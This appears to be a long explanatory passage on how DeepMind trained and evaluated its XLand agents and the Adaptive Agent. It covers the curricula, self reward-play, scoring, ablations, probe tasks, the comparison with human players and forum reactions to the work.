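- **It isn't too easy for the agent.** The agent must rarely get a high score. With one illustrative setting, the system rejects a task if the agent earns more than 450 of the possible 900 in any of its ten attempts.
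- **It isn't too hard for the agent.** The agent must usually do better than the random policy by some margin, for example by more than 2 points in all ten attempts.
- **Random actions don't do well.** The random policy's average score must be below a limit, for example 5 points.

The system repeats these checks as the agent learns, so the set of training tasks changes with the agent's abilities. Nobody programmed the system to introduce stronger opponents, but easier tasks stopped passing the checks. From the third generation onwards, the tasks that passed had stronger co-players, more competitive goals, fewer options to choose from, and more conditions that the agent had to change before it could earn any reward.

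The second check requires the agent to beat random play, so it never trains on a task where it has no success at all. It can reach harder tasks only if skills from easier ones already bring it some success on them. This favours general skills, but it can also exclude whole kinds of task that need several new skills at once.

### Selecting among agents

The limits in these checks also need adjusting, because limits that help a beginner may hold back a skilled agent. DeepMind used *population-based training*, which trains several agents side by side, each with its own limits and learning rate. After an initial 500 million steps, the system compares the agents every 100 million steps on a separate set of validation tasks. If one agent does at least as well as another at each of three points in the range of scores, and more than 1% better overall, its weights, settings and current training tasks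 replace those of the weaker agent. The system then changes some of the copied settings at random, typically by multiplying or dividing them by 1.1 or 1.2.

The LessWrong walkthrough compares this to natural selection. Reward changes each agent's weights, and breadth of success determines which agents continue, so training selects on outcomes in two ways. Selecting for breadth matters because an agent could raise its average reward by perfecting a few kinds of task, but would then be less likely to replace its rivals.

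DeepMind ran the whole process five times in a row and called each run a *generation*. The best agent from one generation helped train the next through *distillation*. For the first 4 billion steps, the training penalized a new network when its action probabilities differed from those of the earlier agent. The researchers switched off this penalty whenever the agent had just been in a rewarding state, so the new agent could copy the earlier agent's way of reaching the goal but had to learn from its own reward how to keep the goal satisfied.

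The pool of co-players began with a policy that did nothing and one that acted at random. The best agent of each generation then joined the pool, so later agents faced more capable co-players. An agent never trained against current or earlier versions of itself from the same generation.

### Self reward-play

In the first two generations, DeepMind didn't use XLand's ordinary reward. It used *self reward-play*, which gives the agent a point for satisfying its goal, then another for undoing it, and so on without resetting the world. If r is the ordinary reward, the new reward is

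r′ₜ = | rₜ − rₜ₋₁ |.

An agent whose goal is to hold a purple sphere earns a point when it picks the sphere up and another when it puts it down, but nothing for continuing to hold it. Rewards that come after the next pickup or drop also don't count in training, so the agent learns to pick up or put down the sphere as quickly as possible.

Self reward-play is meant to encourage exploration. An agent that can't see its reward takes a risk whenever it moves an object, because the goal may already hold and the move may undo it. With ordinary reward, an agent early in training can therefore learn to leave objects alone. Self reward-play makes it worthwhile both to reach the goal and to undo it.

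The first two generations were trained with self reward-play, which complicates any claim that outcome reward alone produced the agents' behaviour. Self reward-play doesn't specify how an agent should pick up a sphere, but it was designed to reward agents for changing the world. Later generations could inherit that habit through distillation, so if a final-generation agent moves objects around until its goal holds, some of that tendency may come from the first two generations.

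### Scoring without a known maximum

Raw scores are hard to compare across XLand tasks. A perfect policy might earn 850 points on a task where the player starts beside its goal, but only 100 on a task where an equally good opponent competes for the same object. Averaging raw scores would mostly reflect the tasks with high possible scores.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score on each game by a reference value, the *normalizer*, to get its *normalized score*. The normalizer is the highest score that any mixture of a set of reference agents could guarantee against the least favourable co-players. This is the value at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

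DeepMind then sorts the normalized scores from lowest to highest and reads off the *percentiles*. The 10th percentile is the score that the agent equals or exceeds on 90% of tasks, and the 50th percentile is the median. DeepMind also reports *participation*, the percentage of tasks on which the agent earns any reward.

The following example shows why they don't use the mean. Three agents each play five tasks:

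| Agent | Normalized scores | Mean | Participation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.4 |
| C | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.8 |

A and B have the same mean, but A fails completely on most tasks. One agent ranks above another only if it scores at least as well at every percentile from 0 to 50 and better at one or more. B therefore ranks above A. A's perfect scores on two tasks don't affect the ranking because they lie above the 50th percentile. Neither B nor C ranks above the other, because C does better on most tasks but fails one that B can manage.

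This measure suits the question of steering better than a mean does, because the definition of steering includes reliability across many conditions. But participation is a very low bar, since it requires only one rewarding step out of 900, or about an eighth of a second. It also counts an agent that reaches its goal by accident and immediately leaves it the same as one that keeps the goal satisfied for two minutes.

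The normalizer also depends on how strong the reference agents are. If their best mixture can guarantee only 50 points in a game, an agent that earns 56 has a normalized score of 112%, even though a skilled player might earn 600. For the test set, the reference agents were a fixed group of policies, including some that DeepMind trained on simpler tasks earlier in the project. A high normalized score shows that an agent improved on those policies, but not that it approached the best possible play or human performance.

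### The test set and the final scores

The test set contained 1,678 pairs of worlds and games, each played with seven different co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The training generator rejected any world or game in the test set, including games that differed from a test game only in the colours of the objects.

These tasks recombined the object types and four relations used in training, so they show that agents could apply known skills to new layouts and combinations of goals. Only the hand-written tasks provide evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar kinds of problem.

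After two generations of self reward-play, the best agent had a participation of 91%, but a normalized score of only 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. The agents of the third generation, which trained on the ordinary reward, soon passed these scores. The final agent, from the fifth generation, reached:

- 95% participation
- 82% at the 10th percentile
- 112% at the median
- an average of 585 out of a possible 900 points on the 42 hand-written tasks

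Participation is a weak measure of the agent's improvement between generations. It rose by only 4 percentage points, while the score at the 10th percentile more than tripled. The final agent earned nothing on about 5% of tasks, but it earned at least 82% of the reference value on 90% of tasks. Where it could earn any reward, it usually did about as well as the best mixture of reference agents or better.

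Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks in which the final agent earned no reward and concluded that even a human could not solve them. They based this conclusion on an analysis of the tasks and report no human scores. Most of the tasks required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a rare physics bug had put the necessary object out of reach. With these tasks removed, the agent earned some reward in every remaining task. Whether the agent can get a co-player onto a certain floor also depends on the co-player. In one hand-written task, the co-player follows the agent around, so the agent could succeed by leading it to the right floor, but it failed at that too.

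Scores on the hand-written tasks avoid the problem of the normalizer because they cannot exceed 900. An average of 585 is therefore at least 65% of the best possible result, and probably more, since even a perfect player needs time to reach its goal. The average includes six tasks on which the agent earned no reward and an easy one that only required it to stay where it started.

The agent's normalized scores were highest on competitive games, goals with many conditions, and goals that required it to bring objects together. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agent improved most on the hardest tasks. The pattern could also reflect the normalization, because the older agents it was based on had trained on simpler tasks and were probably weakest on these games.

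### Which parts of the training mattered

Stooke and colleagues used *ablation*, removing parts of the process one at a time or in combination, to find out what each part contributed.

For the early stage, DeepMind trained agents from scratch. The full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell substantially when DeepMind removed the automatic choice of tasks or replaced self reward-play with the ordinary reward. With both changes, the agent learned nothing useful, so outcome reward on a broad, unfiltered set of tasks was not enough to get learning started.

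For the later stage, they trained agents on the ordinary reward for 20 billion steps, with an agent trained by self reward-play as the teacher for the first 4 billion. They compared the normalized scores at the 10th percentile:

| Change to the method | Approximate loss |
|---|---|
| Replace population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings | 20% |
| Also replace the goal-attention module with a simpler network | a further 30% |
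| Remove only the automatic choice of tasks | 65% |

Performance fell most when the tasks were changed and the reward and network were kept the same. This is the closest the experiment comes to a controlled test of how the task distribution affects what an agent learns, and it supports the view that tasks of suitable difficulty matter a great deal. The researchers did not vary the number of training worlds or games, so the results don't show how much variety an agent needs to learn general skills instead of habits suited to particular worlds.

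Removing the goal-attention module lowered the agent's performance, so part of its ability depends on a structure its designers supplied. That structure can't explain all of the agent's ability, though, because the simpler network kept most of the performance.

The researchers continued training the fourth generation and compared it with the fifth, which had started with new networks that learned to copy the best fourth-generation agent. The fifth generation overtook the fourth even when both had trained for the same amount of time.

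### Learning a single new task

Stooke and colleagues tested whether general training helps an agent learn a specific task. They *fine-tuned* the final agent on some of the hand-written tasks, training it on each for another 100 million steps without population-based training or the automatic choice of tasks. Each run took about 30 minutes of computing time and covered 111,000 episodes, or 154 days of play at normal speed.

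Agents trained from scratch on these tasks for the same number of steps averaged 9% of the 900-point limit and scored nothing on most of the tasks. The general agent averaged 39% before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. The researchers also report an average improvement of 340%. That is much more than the doubling from 39% to 77%, probably because it averages the percentage gains on individual tasks, which can be enormous when the initial score is very low. After fine-tuning, the agent also solved the task with the co-player that follows it, by learning to lead the co-player to the right floor.

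The comparison with training from scratch is strong evidence that the agent had acquired reusable skills. It is weaker evidence of steering, because an agent that practises one task more than 100,000 times can succeed with a fixed routine. Fine-tuning is also not test-time adaptation, since it changes the network's weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the Adaptive Agent, which was trained in an expanded XLand 2.0 to adapt at test time.

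## Probe tasks in XLand: tool use, changed goals and failures

The tasks in XLand's test set recombined pieces the agents already knew from training. To see how the agents behaved in less familiar conditions, DeepMind's researchers wrote *probe tasks* by hand, each aimed at one ability or limit. In some of them, the world had no ramp to a higher floor, a co-player was new to the agent, or the goal changed partway through an episode. The training generator could produce some of these situations only very rarely and others not at all. Probe tasks yield far fewer results than the test set, but they show how an agent acts where memorized experience is least likely to help.

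### Two generations on hand-written games

Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations on several hand-written games. In capture the flag, a player earns reward while its own cube and its opponent's cube both touch the floor of its base. Neither agent had trained on this game, but both could reach the opponent's base and take the cube. The fourth-generation agent often couldn't find its way back to its own base, and its opponent often hit it with a tagging gadget, which sends a player back to its starting position. The fifth-generation agent usually got the cube back to its base.

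In king of the hill, a player earns reward while it is alone at the top. Once there, both agents stayed and pushed the co-player away whenever it came near, which is a simple case of recovering from obstacles. The fourth-generation agent sometimes got stuck in a loop on the way up and never reached the top.

Another game rewards a player while a sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom of a slope nor being held. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body. The agent often pinned the sphere against a wall and then collected reward for the rest of the episode without moving. Both methods are valid because the reward doesn't distinguish between a falling sphere and a trapped one, but the fifth-generation agent's method kept the sphere in a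 rewarded state for much longer.

The fifth-generation agent still missed some easy solutions. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, a player earns reward for holding any sphere unless the opponent holds the colour that beats it. The opponent always tried to hold yellow, which beats black. The fourth-generation agent tended to pick a sphere at random and earned nothing when it picked black. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and kept it while the opponent tried to take it back. Neither agent deliberately went for purple, which beats yellow and which the opponent wasn't trying to hold.

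### A better option comes into view

The researchers also describe three single episodes in detail. In one, the agent can meet its goal in any of three ways, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or putting it near a yellow sphere. The agent starts with its back to the sphere but can see the pyramid and the floor. It picks up the pyramid and looks for a way to the orange floor. About 2.5 seconds into the episode, the sphere comes into view. The network's predicted reward for the sphere option jumps, its prediction for the whole goal rises with it, and the agent carries the pyramid to the sphere instead.

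Stooke and colleagues think this hints at "intentional decisions" about which option to pursue. But the goal-attention module was built to compare options, so the switch partly reflects the network's design. The forum writer 1a3orn, in *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, judged the achievement "much, much less impressive" for this reason. Both options also begin with picking up the pyramid, so the agent only had to change its destination.

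The episode shows that the agent could drop one way of satisfying its goal when a better one appeared. It is weaker evidence on the other tests of steering. The goal stayed the same and its form was common in XLand, so the description gives no reason to think the task fell outside the range of training.

### A slab becomes a ramp

The episode with the slab differs more from the training tasks. The agent's goal is to be near a purple pyramid on a higher floor, and no ramp leads up to it. The training generator could not produce a world like this, because its rules for joining tiles always left a way up.

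The agent first moves around a block as if looking for a ramp, then starts throwing objects. Around five seconds into the episode, a thrown slab lands with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent uses its freezing gadget to hold the slab in place. It then sees the pyramid beyond the slab, the network's predicted reward rises quickly, and the agent walks up the slab to the pyramid. A frozen object stays still for only five seconds, so the agent has to cross quickly or freeze the slab again.

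The researchers suggest that the agent threw objects either to look for a ramp hidden under them or out of a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it had no better course of action. In the second case, the slab landed in the right place by luck. Training could also have taught the freezing and the climb as separate habits, since freezing a moving object and walking up a slope both help in many ordinary XLand tasks. The agent may have combined familiar habits in a new order without predicting that a slab could serve as a ramp.

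XLand's goals never mention slabs, so training never rewarded the agent just for moving one. If it learned to handle slabs, it was because this helped with other goals or because it had learned to move objects in general. Self reward-play in the first two generations could plausibly have taught it the general habit.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. If the agent were trying to make a route, its throws should land near the ledge more often than elsewhere, and it should throw less when the only loose objects are too small to climb. If it were in the habit of stirring things up, it should throw any object, in all directions. Stooke and colleagues report no such comparison.

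### Three cubes in an open room

In the third episode, the agent is in a large open room with three cubes it can reach. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple cube but not near each other. In XLand, "near" means within one metre. The solution is to place the cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle.

Each of the three conditions can be true or false, and one of the eight combinations earns reward. The puzzle is harder than choosing among eight options, because the agent has to place physical cubes and only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in the room satisfies the goal.

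The agent first brings all three cubes together. At around 10 seconds, the yellow and black cubes are too close to each other, and the agent looks over the arrangement and starts moving the cubes again. It repeats this several times. At around 50 seconds, it reaches an arrangement that satisfies the goal, looks it over and stops moving the cubes.

The most informative part is that the agent stopped. As 1a3orn points out, an agent that receives no reward signal can't just keep fiddling with things until a reward arrives. If the cubes stayed in place for the remaining 70 seconds, the agent earned about 525 of the possible 900 points, whereas continued shuffling would have earned reward only when the cubes happened to be in the right place. Yet the network's predicted reward remained low after the agent had found the solution, so recognizing the goal may not fully explain why it stopped.

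Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent generally falls back on this kind of experimentation when it can't solve a task directly. This episode shows recovery from failed attempts more clearly than the slab episode does, because the agent corrected its own arrangement several times. The behavior is also a form of test-time adaptation, since the agent's weights stayed fixed, but nothing in the episode shows that the agent used what it learned from one arrangement to choose the next.

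### How often did this happen?

The paper's account of the three episodes doesn't report how often the agent switched options, built a ramp or solved the cube puzzle. DeepMind wrote that such behaviours occur consistently, but gave no counts. The account also doesn't report how a random policy or an earlier agent did in the same three worlds.

Steering means bringing about an outcome *reliably*, so one success can't establish it. Each episode shows only that the trained network can produce the behaviour. The slab episode shows that the agent could reach its target by a kind of route it hadn't trained on, but not that it would still reach the target if the researchers moved the slab.

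### Changing the goal partway through

Stooke and colleagues did report a controlled comparison for the changed-goal test. They drew 500 tasks from the test set whose goals each had a single condition, and made the co-players stand still. Each run lasted one and a half normal episodes, or about three minutes. The agent had one goal for the first minute, when its score didn't count. The researchers then changed the goal and scored the remaining two minutes.

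For comparison, they ran the same agent on the same games but cleared its memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode with a fixed goal had begun. The two scores were almost identical. They also tested a random policy for reference.

This is good evidence that the agent pursues whatever goal its input currently specifies. An agent that had settled on its original target would have lost points after the change. The result is less surprising given that the goal-attention module comes after the memory.

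The two agents scored nearly the same, even though the one that kept its memory had already spent a minute in the world and could have benefited from knowing the layout. The other had to start again without that knowledge. Perhaps knowing the layout was of little help in such simple tasks, or the agent made little use of what it knew, or a small benefit offset a small loss from remembering the old goal. The published comparison isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

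The test also used only goals that XLand's notation can express. The network cannot take a goal such as "(A or B) and (C or D)" in that form. In the discussion under 1a3orn's walkthrough, a reader pointed out that the goal can be rewritten as "(A and C) or (A and D) or (B and C) or ...". Another replied that a random generator would almost never produce that pattern. The network could therefore receive such a goal once it was rewritten, but had probably almost never trained on one.

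### Thirteen versions of one agent

To study how behaviour towards other players changed during training, the researchers saved 13 copies of a fifth-generation agent, from early to late in its training. They played every copy against every other and against itself, running each of the 169 pairings in 1,000 different worlds. The agent had never trained against any of these copies. Unlike the case studies, these probes have large samples and compare behaviour across training.

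In hide and seek, later copies of the agent were generally better at hiding and seeking. For a time, the best hider was a progressively later copy while the best seeker was still an early one, and then the pattern reversed. The agent had never trained on hide and seek. Stooke and colleagues think the improvement came from other games, including ones in which the agent had to see a co-player that was pursuing an unrelated goal.

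Another game tested *conflict avoidance*. One agent had to place either of two spheres on a certain floor, while the other agent had to place a specific one of them on a different floor. Both spheres were equally far from the first agent's target floor, so its only reason to prefer one was to avoid conflict with the other agent. Later copies chose the sphere without the conflict more often, but on average this did not necessarily earn them more reward. Early copies, which did not avoid conflict, earned less reward the more their co-players had been trained.

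The researchers also built a version of *Chicken*, a game in which each player gains by pressing on if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. The agent tended to dominate copies of itself from very early in training. Against a current copy of itself, it cooperated more as training went on. Their explanation is that cooperation requires skill from both players, which an early copy may lack. Another possibility is that an early copy is too weak to punish an agent that presses on.

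Conflict avoidance resembles steering in that the agent removes a likely obstacle before it appears. But if the choice doesn't raise the score in this game, the researchers can't infer from the game alone that the agent makes it for the sake of the outcome. Training against stronger co-players in other games could have taught the agent to keep away from objects that others want. The researchers can tell from the change across the 13 copies that the tendency developed with training, but not which part of the training produced it, since the reward, the co-players and the chosen tasks all acted together.

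### Where the agent failed

The agent earned no reward on some probe tasks. In the *gap tasks*, it must build a ramp across a chasm to get near an object on the far side, but it falls in and can't get out. Training worlds contained no inescapable places, so walking over an edge had never trapped the agent. The theoretical guarantees for domain randomization also fail when an environment contains inescapable places.

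The agent failed on tasks with several floors and no ramps, where it would have had to build more than one ramp. This fits the view that in the slab episode the agent got a ramp by luck and then used it well because of good habits. Suppose, for illustration, that throwing objects about produces a usable ramp in one episode out of five. If a second ramp is equally hard, both would appear in about one episode out of 25, and less often if time ran short. An agent that understood how to build a ramp should find the second about as easy as the first. The failure is not decisive evidence, because the agent may also have lacked suitable objects on the upper floor or the skill to carry them up.

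The agent's third notable failure was a task in which it had to lead a co-player to a certain floor. The co-player follows the agent, but the agent can't see the co-player's goal, so it would have to test how the co-player reacts to its movements. The agent rearranged cubes until they fitted, but it didn't experiment on another player in the same way. The curriculum may partly explain this. It left out tasks on which the agent had no success, so the agent probably had little practice at moving co-players.

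The agent solved this task after fine-tuning, so the network could represent the necessary behaviour but had not learned it in the original training. This suggests that the agent lacked the skill rather than having a different goal. The same is likely true of the chasm, since an agent that pursued the target without knowing about traps would walk towards the target. Neither result looks like goal misgeneralization, in which the agent would competently pursue a different goal.

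1a3orn "very strongly" suspected that a slightly wider set of training worlds, including some that required ramps, would have made such tasks easy. Rohin Shah (2021) proposed a rule that leads to the same expectation in *Building agents that know how to experiment*, an issue of his AI alignment newsletter. He wrote that, as a rough approximation, a trained network copes with a new value of some feature only if that feature varied during training. If every pyramid in training is yellow, for example, the network can specialize in yellow pyramids. Escapability did not vary in XLand's training worlds, because every place in them had a way out.

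### How readers on the forums took it

In *DeepMind*, a LessWrong post about the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo called the agents "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI", a reference to the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. He expected the equivalent of the far more capable GPT-3 after two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computation. He also described the agents as "extremely crappy" artificial general intelligence, with a wide range of abilities but little competence in them. 1a3orn thought the agents were probably much stupider than a mouse, but perhaps the first artificial agents it made sense to compare with one.

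A commenter under *DeepMind* listed limitations relevant to the probes. The laws of physics never change in XLand, and its goals use very simple logic. On some tasks, the agent also seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until one worked. The commenter argued that the agent could recognize success but was less able to plan for it, and that recognizing success is comparatively easy because ordinary handwritten code computes XLand's reward.

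Kokotajlo replied that humans also evolved under one set of physical laws, and that the agents' simple general strategies could improve smoothly with larger networks and more varied training. The commenter answered that the work's novelty lay in handling tasks without vast amounts of training on them, so readers should separate the parts of a task that were new from those the agent had repeated endlessly. By that standard, physics contributed nothing to the agent's generality. The same distinction is useful for interpreting the probes. In the slab episode, the missing ramp was new, but the agent was thoroughly familiar with the weight of objects, the gadget and the controls.

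Another reader defended the trial-and-error strategy of moving things around until something works. This reader thought it was difficult for trained networks to learn, because an agent has to apply it to the right objects, use it only when it has nothing better, and stop as soon as it succeeds. The reader also predicted that fine-tuning XLand agents in other physical environments would go well.

Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving his own views, predicted the opposite, that the agents would fail in any environment that did not look very much like XLand. He thought they had learned general strategies for one class of games, not for problem solving. He still considered the research impressive, and expected the same techniques to work in broader and more realistic settings. A commenter on 1a3orn's walkthrough who had worked on randomized training environments at OpenAI doubted that they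 would, arguing that building realistic worlds takes enormous effort and that trained agents readily exploit errors in physics simulators.

The probes could not settle this dispute because they all took place inside XLand with its usual physics. DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, tested an agent on environment rules it had not encountered in training.

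## The Adaptive Agent: learning the rules of a new task by trial and error

In the first XLand, objects behaved the same way in every task, so an agent never had to find out what would happen when two of them met. DeepMind's next system, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), trained in XLand 2.0, where the rules for these interactions change from task to task and the agent often has to discover them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* tests whether an agent with fixed weights can learn such rules within a few short attempts and then use them.

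### Rules that objects follow

XLand 2.0 adds *production rules*. A rule consists of a condition, such as "the yellow sphere is near the black cube", and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the new ones appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces them.

Tasks differ in how much of their rules they show the agent. Some show every rule in full. Others hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that it exists, or hide one object wherever it appears in the rules. A task can also show two objects but hide the relation that triggers the rule, so the agent has to find out whether they must touch or only come within a metre of each other.

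The generator builds a single-player game backwards from its goal. If the goal is to hold a black cube, the generator adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger in order to create one. The world starts with the ingredients for the first rule and up to ten irrelevant objects. The generator then adds *dead ends*, rules that use up an object and produce only irrelevant ones. A dead end may use up something the agent needs and make the task impossible for the rest of the trial. In the first XLand, an agent that didn't know what to do could throw objects around until something worked, but in these games that could destroy the only sphere that leads to the goal.

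The system allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. For its main single-player agent, DeepMind generated a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

### Short trials and a lasting memory

A trial lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, depending on the task, and never ends early. A training episode contains one to six trials of the same task. After each trial the world returns to its starting state, except that the agent faces a random direction and keeps its memory. As with the three boxes, memory helps because the hidden facts stay the same from one trial to the next. Training discounts future reward at the same rate across trial boundaries as within a trial, so a discovery in the first trial gets credit for reward in the second.

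The agent still earns reward only while its goal holds. Unlike the earlier XLand agents, AdA's policy receives the reward from the previous step as an input. It also receives the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action, the time left and the number of trials remaining.

AdA's training relies more purely on outcome reward than that of its predecessors. DeepMind did not use self reward-play, and the network has no goal-attention module. Instead, the network condenses the goal into eight numbers and merges them with the other inputs. The designers still helped the agent by giving it the reward and the number of remaining trials as direct inputs, both of which are useful for learning by trial and error.

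### Choosing tasks that still surprise the agent

AdA's main automatic curriculum was *prioritized level replay*, which keeps an archive of up to 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions are still poor. The procedure works as follows:

1. Four times out of five, the system draws a random task from the pool and lets the agent play it without learning from it. It then gives the task a fitness score.
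2. If this score is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task enters the archive. Once the archive is full, the task with the lowest score drops out.
3. One time out of five, the system draws a task from the archive and trains the agent on it for 30 trials. It favours tasks with high scores and tasks that it has not replayed for a while, whose scores may be out of date.

The fitness score comes from the agent's errors in predicting its own future reward. At each step the error is

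δ = | r + γv′ − v |,

where v is the future reward the agent expected before the step, r is the reward it then received, and v′ is what it expects afterwards. Suppose it expects 2 points, then earns 1 and now expects 6 more. With γ at 0.9, the error is |1 + 5.4 − 2| = 4.4. The agent did much better than it expected, so it had probably not understood something about the task.

The system averages these errors over the last trial only. Surprise in the first trial is normal, because the agent doesn't know the rules yet. An agent that is still surprised in the last trial has probably failed to learn them. Errors also tend to be larger in the last trial of a short episode than of a long one, so the system adjusts for the trial's position:

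fitness = (average error − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the usual error and spread for that position. For instance, an average error of 0.35 in a sixth trial, where 0.20 is usual and the spread is 0.05, gives a fitness of 3. An error of 0.50 in a second trial, where 0.40 is usual and the spread is 0.10, gives only 1.

The score is meant to approximate *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned. The approximation is imperfect because prediction errors also tend to grow with the size of the rewards. As in the first XLand, the selected tasks became more complex as the agent improved.

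### Memory, prediction and a smaller teacher

AdA's memory is a *Transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models. Unlike a plain recurrent network, it stores its internal activity from earlier steps and uses *attention* to weigh how relevant each step is now. It can draw on about 1,800 steps, just enough for the longest training episode of six trials of 40 seconds each.

The learning algorithm, Muesli, is *model-based*, which means that the network also learns to predict consequences. From each step, a small recurrent module predicts the next few rewards, the future reward to expect and the agent's own action probabilities. Muesli uses its predictions to estimate each action's *advantage*, or how much better that action is than the policy's average choice. It then shifts the policy towards the better actions:

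new P(a) ∝ old P(a) × exp(advantage of a).

The algorithm rescales and caps the advantages so that a single estimate can't change the policy too much. If two actions start out equally likely and have rescaled advantages of +1 and −1, their new target probabilities are 88% and 12%. All this happens during training. When AdA plays, it takes each action directly from the policy's output. Although it is model-based, it doesn't search through possible futures as a chess program does.

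DeepMind used distillation to start training the large network. It first trained a teacher whose Transformer had 23 million weights. The main single-player agent, whose Transformer had 169 million, then trained for 100 billion steps. For the first 4 billion, it also learned to copy the teacher, as in the first XLand. The student chose its own actions during this phase, so it learned what the teacher would do in the situations the student reached. In a separate comparison, a Transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, but clearly better when both had a teacher. Training the single-player AdA took about five weeks on 64 Google TPU chips, including a week for the teacher.

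### Scores relative to a trained copy

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks and on 30 hand-written single-player tasks. The score for a task is the reward AdA earned in the last trial, divided by a reference value. To find the reference, the researchers trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks and took the copy's best last-trial reward with up to 13 trials. If AdA earns 90 points on a task where the copy's best was 150, AdA's score is 0.6.

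A score of 1 therefore means that AdA did as well after a few trials as its copy did after much more practice on those tasks, which may still fall short of perfect play. The copy may also share AdA's weaknesses, in which case the score makes both look better than they are.

The generated tasks used new terrain and new combinations of goals and rules, but they came from the same generator as the training tasks. Success on them shows that AdA can discover new rules of the same kind as those it trained on.

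With more trials, AdA's last-trial score rose on more than 80% of the generated tasks. The gain was especially large between one trial and two, and scores continued to rise up to 13 trials, although training episodes had at most six. With a single trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt did not reduce its first-trial performance.

AdA's score in the first trial was almost the same whether the episode had one trial or eight. An agent that gave up early reward for information should score lower in the first trial of a long episode than in a single-trial one. In terms of the earlier example with ten boxes, AdA behaved like an agent that searches for the prize, and there is no evidence that it used a trial to read the sign. This may be the best policy for XLand 2.0, where trying things out is usually also the way to win. It may also result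 from the training, which counted reward from every trial and discounted later rewards.

### Learning from a failed attempt

One hand-written task, *3 Spheres Jumbled*, closely resembles the three-box problem. Holding the correct one of three spheres creates the goal object, but the player can reach only one sphere in each ten-second trial, so it has to remember which ones it tried earlier.

*Wrong Pair Disappears* is more complicated. The player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One of two hidden rules creates the cube when the player brings about the right condition, and the other destroys objects that the first rule needs. The player also has a limited view and can drop off ledges that it can't climb back up.

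In early trials, AdA tries different combinations of objects. If it finds the right one, the cube appears and AdA can earn reward for the rest of the trial. If it triggers the other rule, the objects vanish and it can no longer make the cube. But the next trial starts with everything back in place, so an agent that remembers the failure can avoid repeating it. Once AdA has found the solution, it collects the correct objects more efficiently in later trials. When AdA is given eight trials, its score on the last one comes close to the fine-tuned copy's.

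DeepMind's researchers call the early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration", but the scores support a more modest description, that AdA tries combinations and remembers what happened. An agent that tried whatever it hadn't tried yet would behave in much the same way in this task. AdA passes the test of recovering from obstacles, but only across trials, because nothing can bring back the destroyed objects until the experimenters' reset between trials.

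The four *Same Signature* tasks are designed to separate adaptation from general skill. According to the website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, they share the same world, objects and number of hidden rules, so AdA cannot tell them apart on the first step. In one, the player must bring together two objects of matching colour. In another, it must trigger three rules in order. A third contains two dead ends. In the fourth, the player must first destroy a black sphere, which would otherwise destroy the goal object as soon as the two were in view of each other. No fixed routine can be best for all four, so an agent has to learn from what it does. On the matching-colours task, AdA tried different objects to find out which rule to trigger.

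The website's videos show common behaviours and do not represent every episode. The scores are more reliable because the researchers averaged 50 runs for each combination of task and number of trials.

### Comparison with 100 people

The "human timescale" in the title refers to an experiment with 100 people. Each player first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works, then attempted the 30 hand-written tasks. Because people remember earlier episodes, each player met each task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Every player had a different task order, with similar tasks spaced apart, to even out the effects of learning carried over between tasks. Technical problems spoiled 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes, which left about 19 people for each combination of task and number of trials.

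People saw a sharper picture than AdA did, 800 by 600 pixels against 96 by 72, and could study the goal and the visible rules for as long as they liked before each trial. They also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for these differences, the researchers also presented each group's scores divided by that group's best score.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as theirs on most tasks, especially over the first few trials. The claim that AdA adapts at human speed therefore covers only how fast scores improve on these 30 tasks, and leaves out earlier practice. The players had 23 tasks to get used to XLand, plus a lifetime of experience with physical objects. AdA had 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play if each step is one of its decisions.

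That experience may explain why people could solve *Spacer Tool* and AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. The fine-tuned copy failed too, and AdA still failed after a human demonstration. In the first XLand, fine-tuning taught an agent to lead a co-player to the right floor, so *Spacer Tool* seems further from AdA's training than that task was from the earlier agent's.

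AdA solved a version of *Small Workstation* with all the rules visible, but people didn't, probably because the task demands very precise control. Eight objects stand on a tall plateau, and the player has to combine them without knocking any over the edge.

### A black cube or a left turn

Two of the navigation tasks have the same layout. The player sees a cube at the start, loses sight of it, and then comes to a fork. In one task the goal is to reach a black cube on the left, and in the other a yellow cube on the right. With only a few trials, AdA did worse on the yellow cube task, where it often explored only the left path for several trials and earned no reward.

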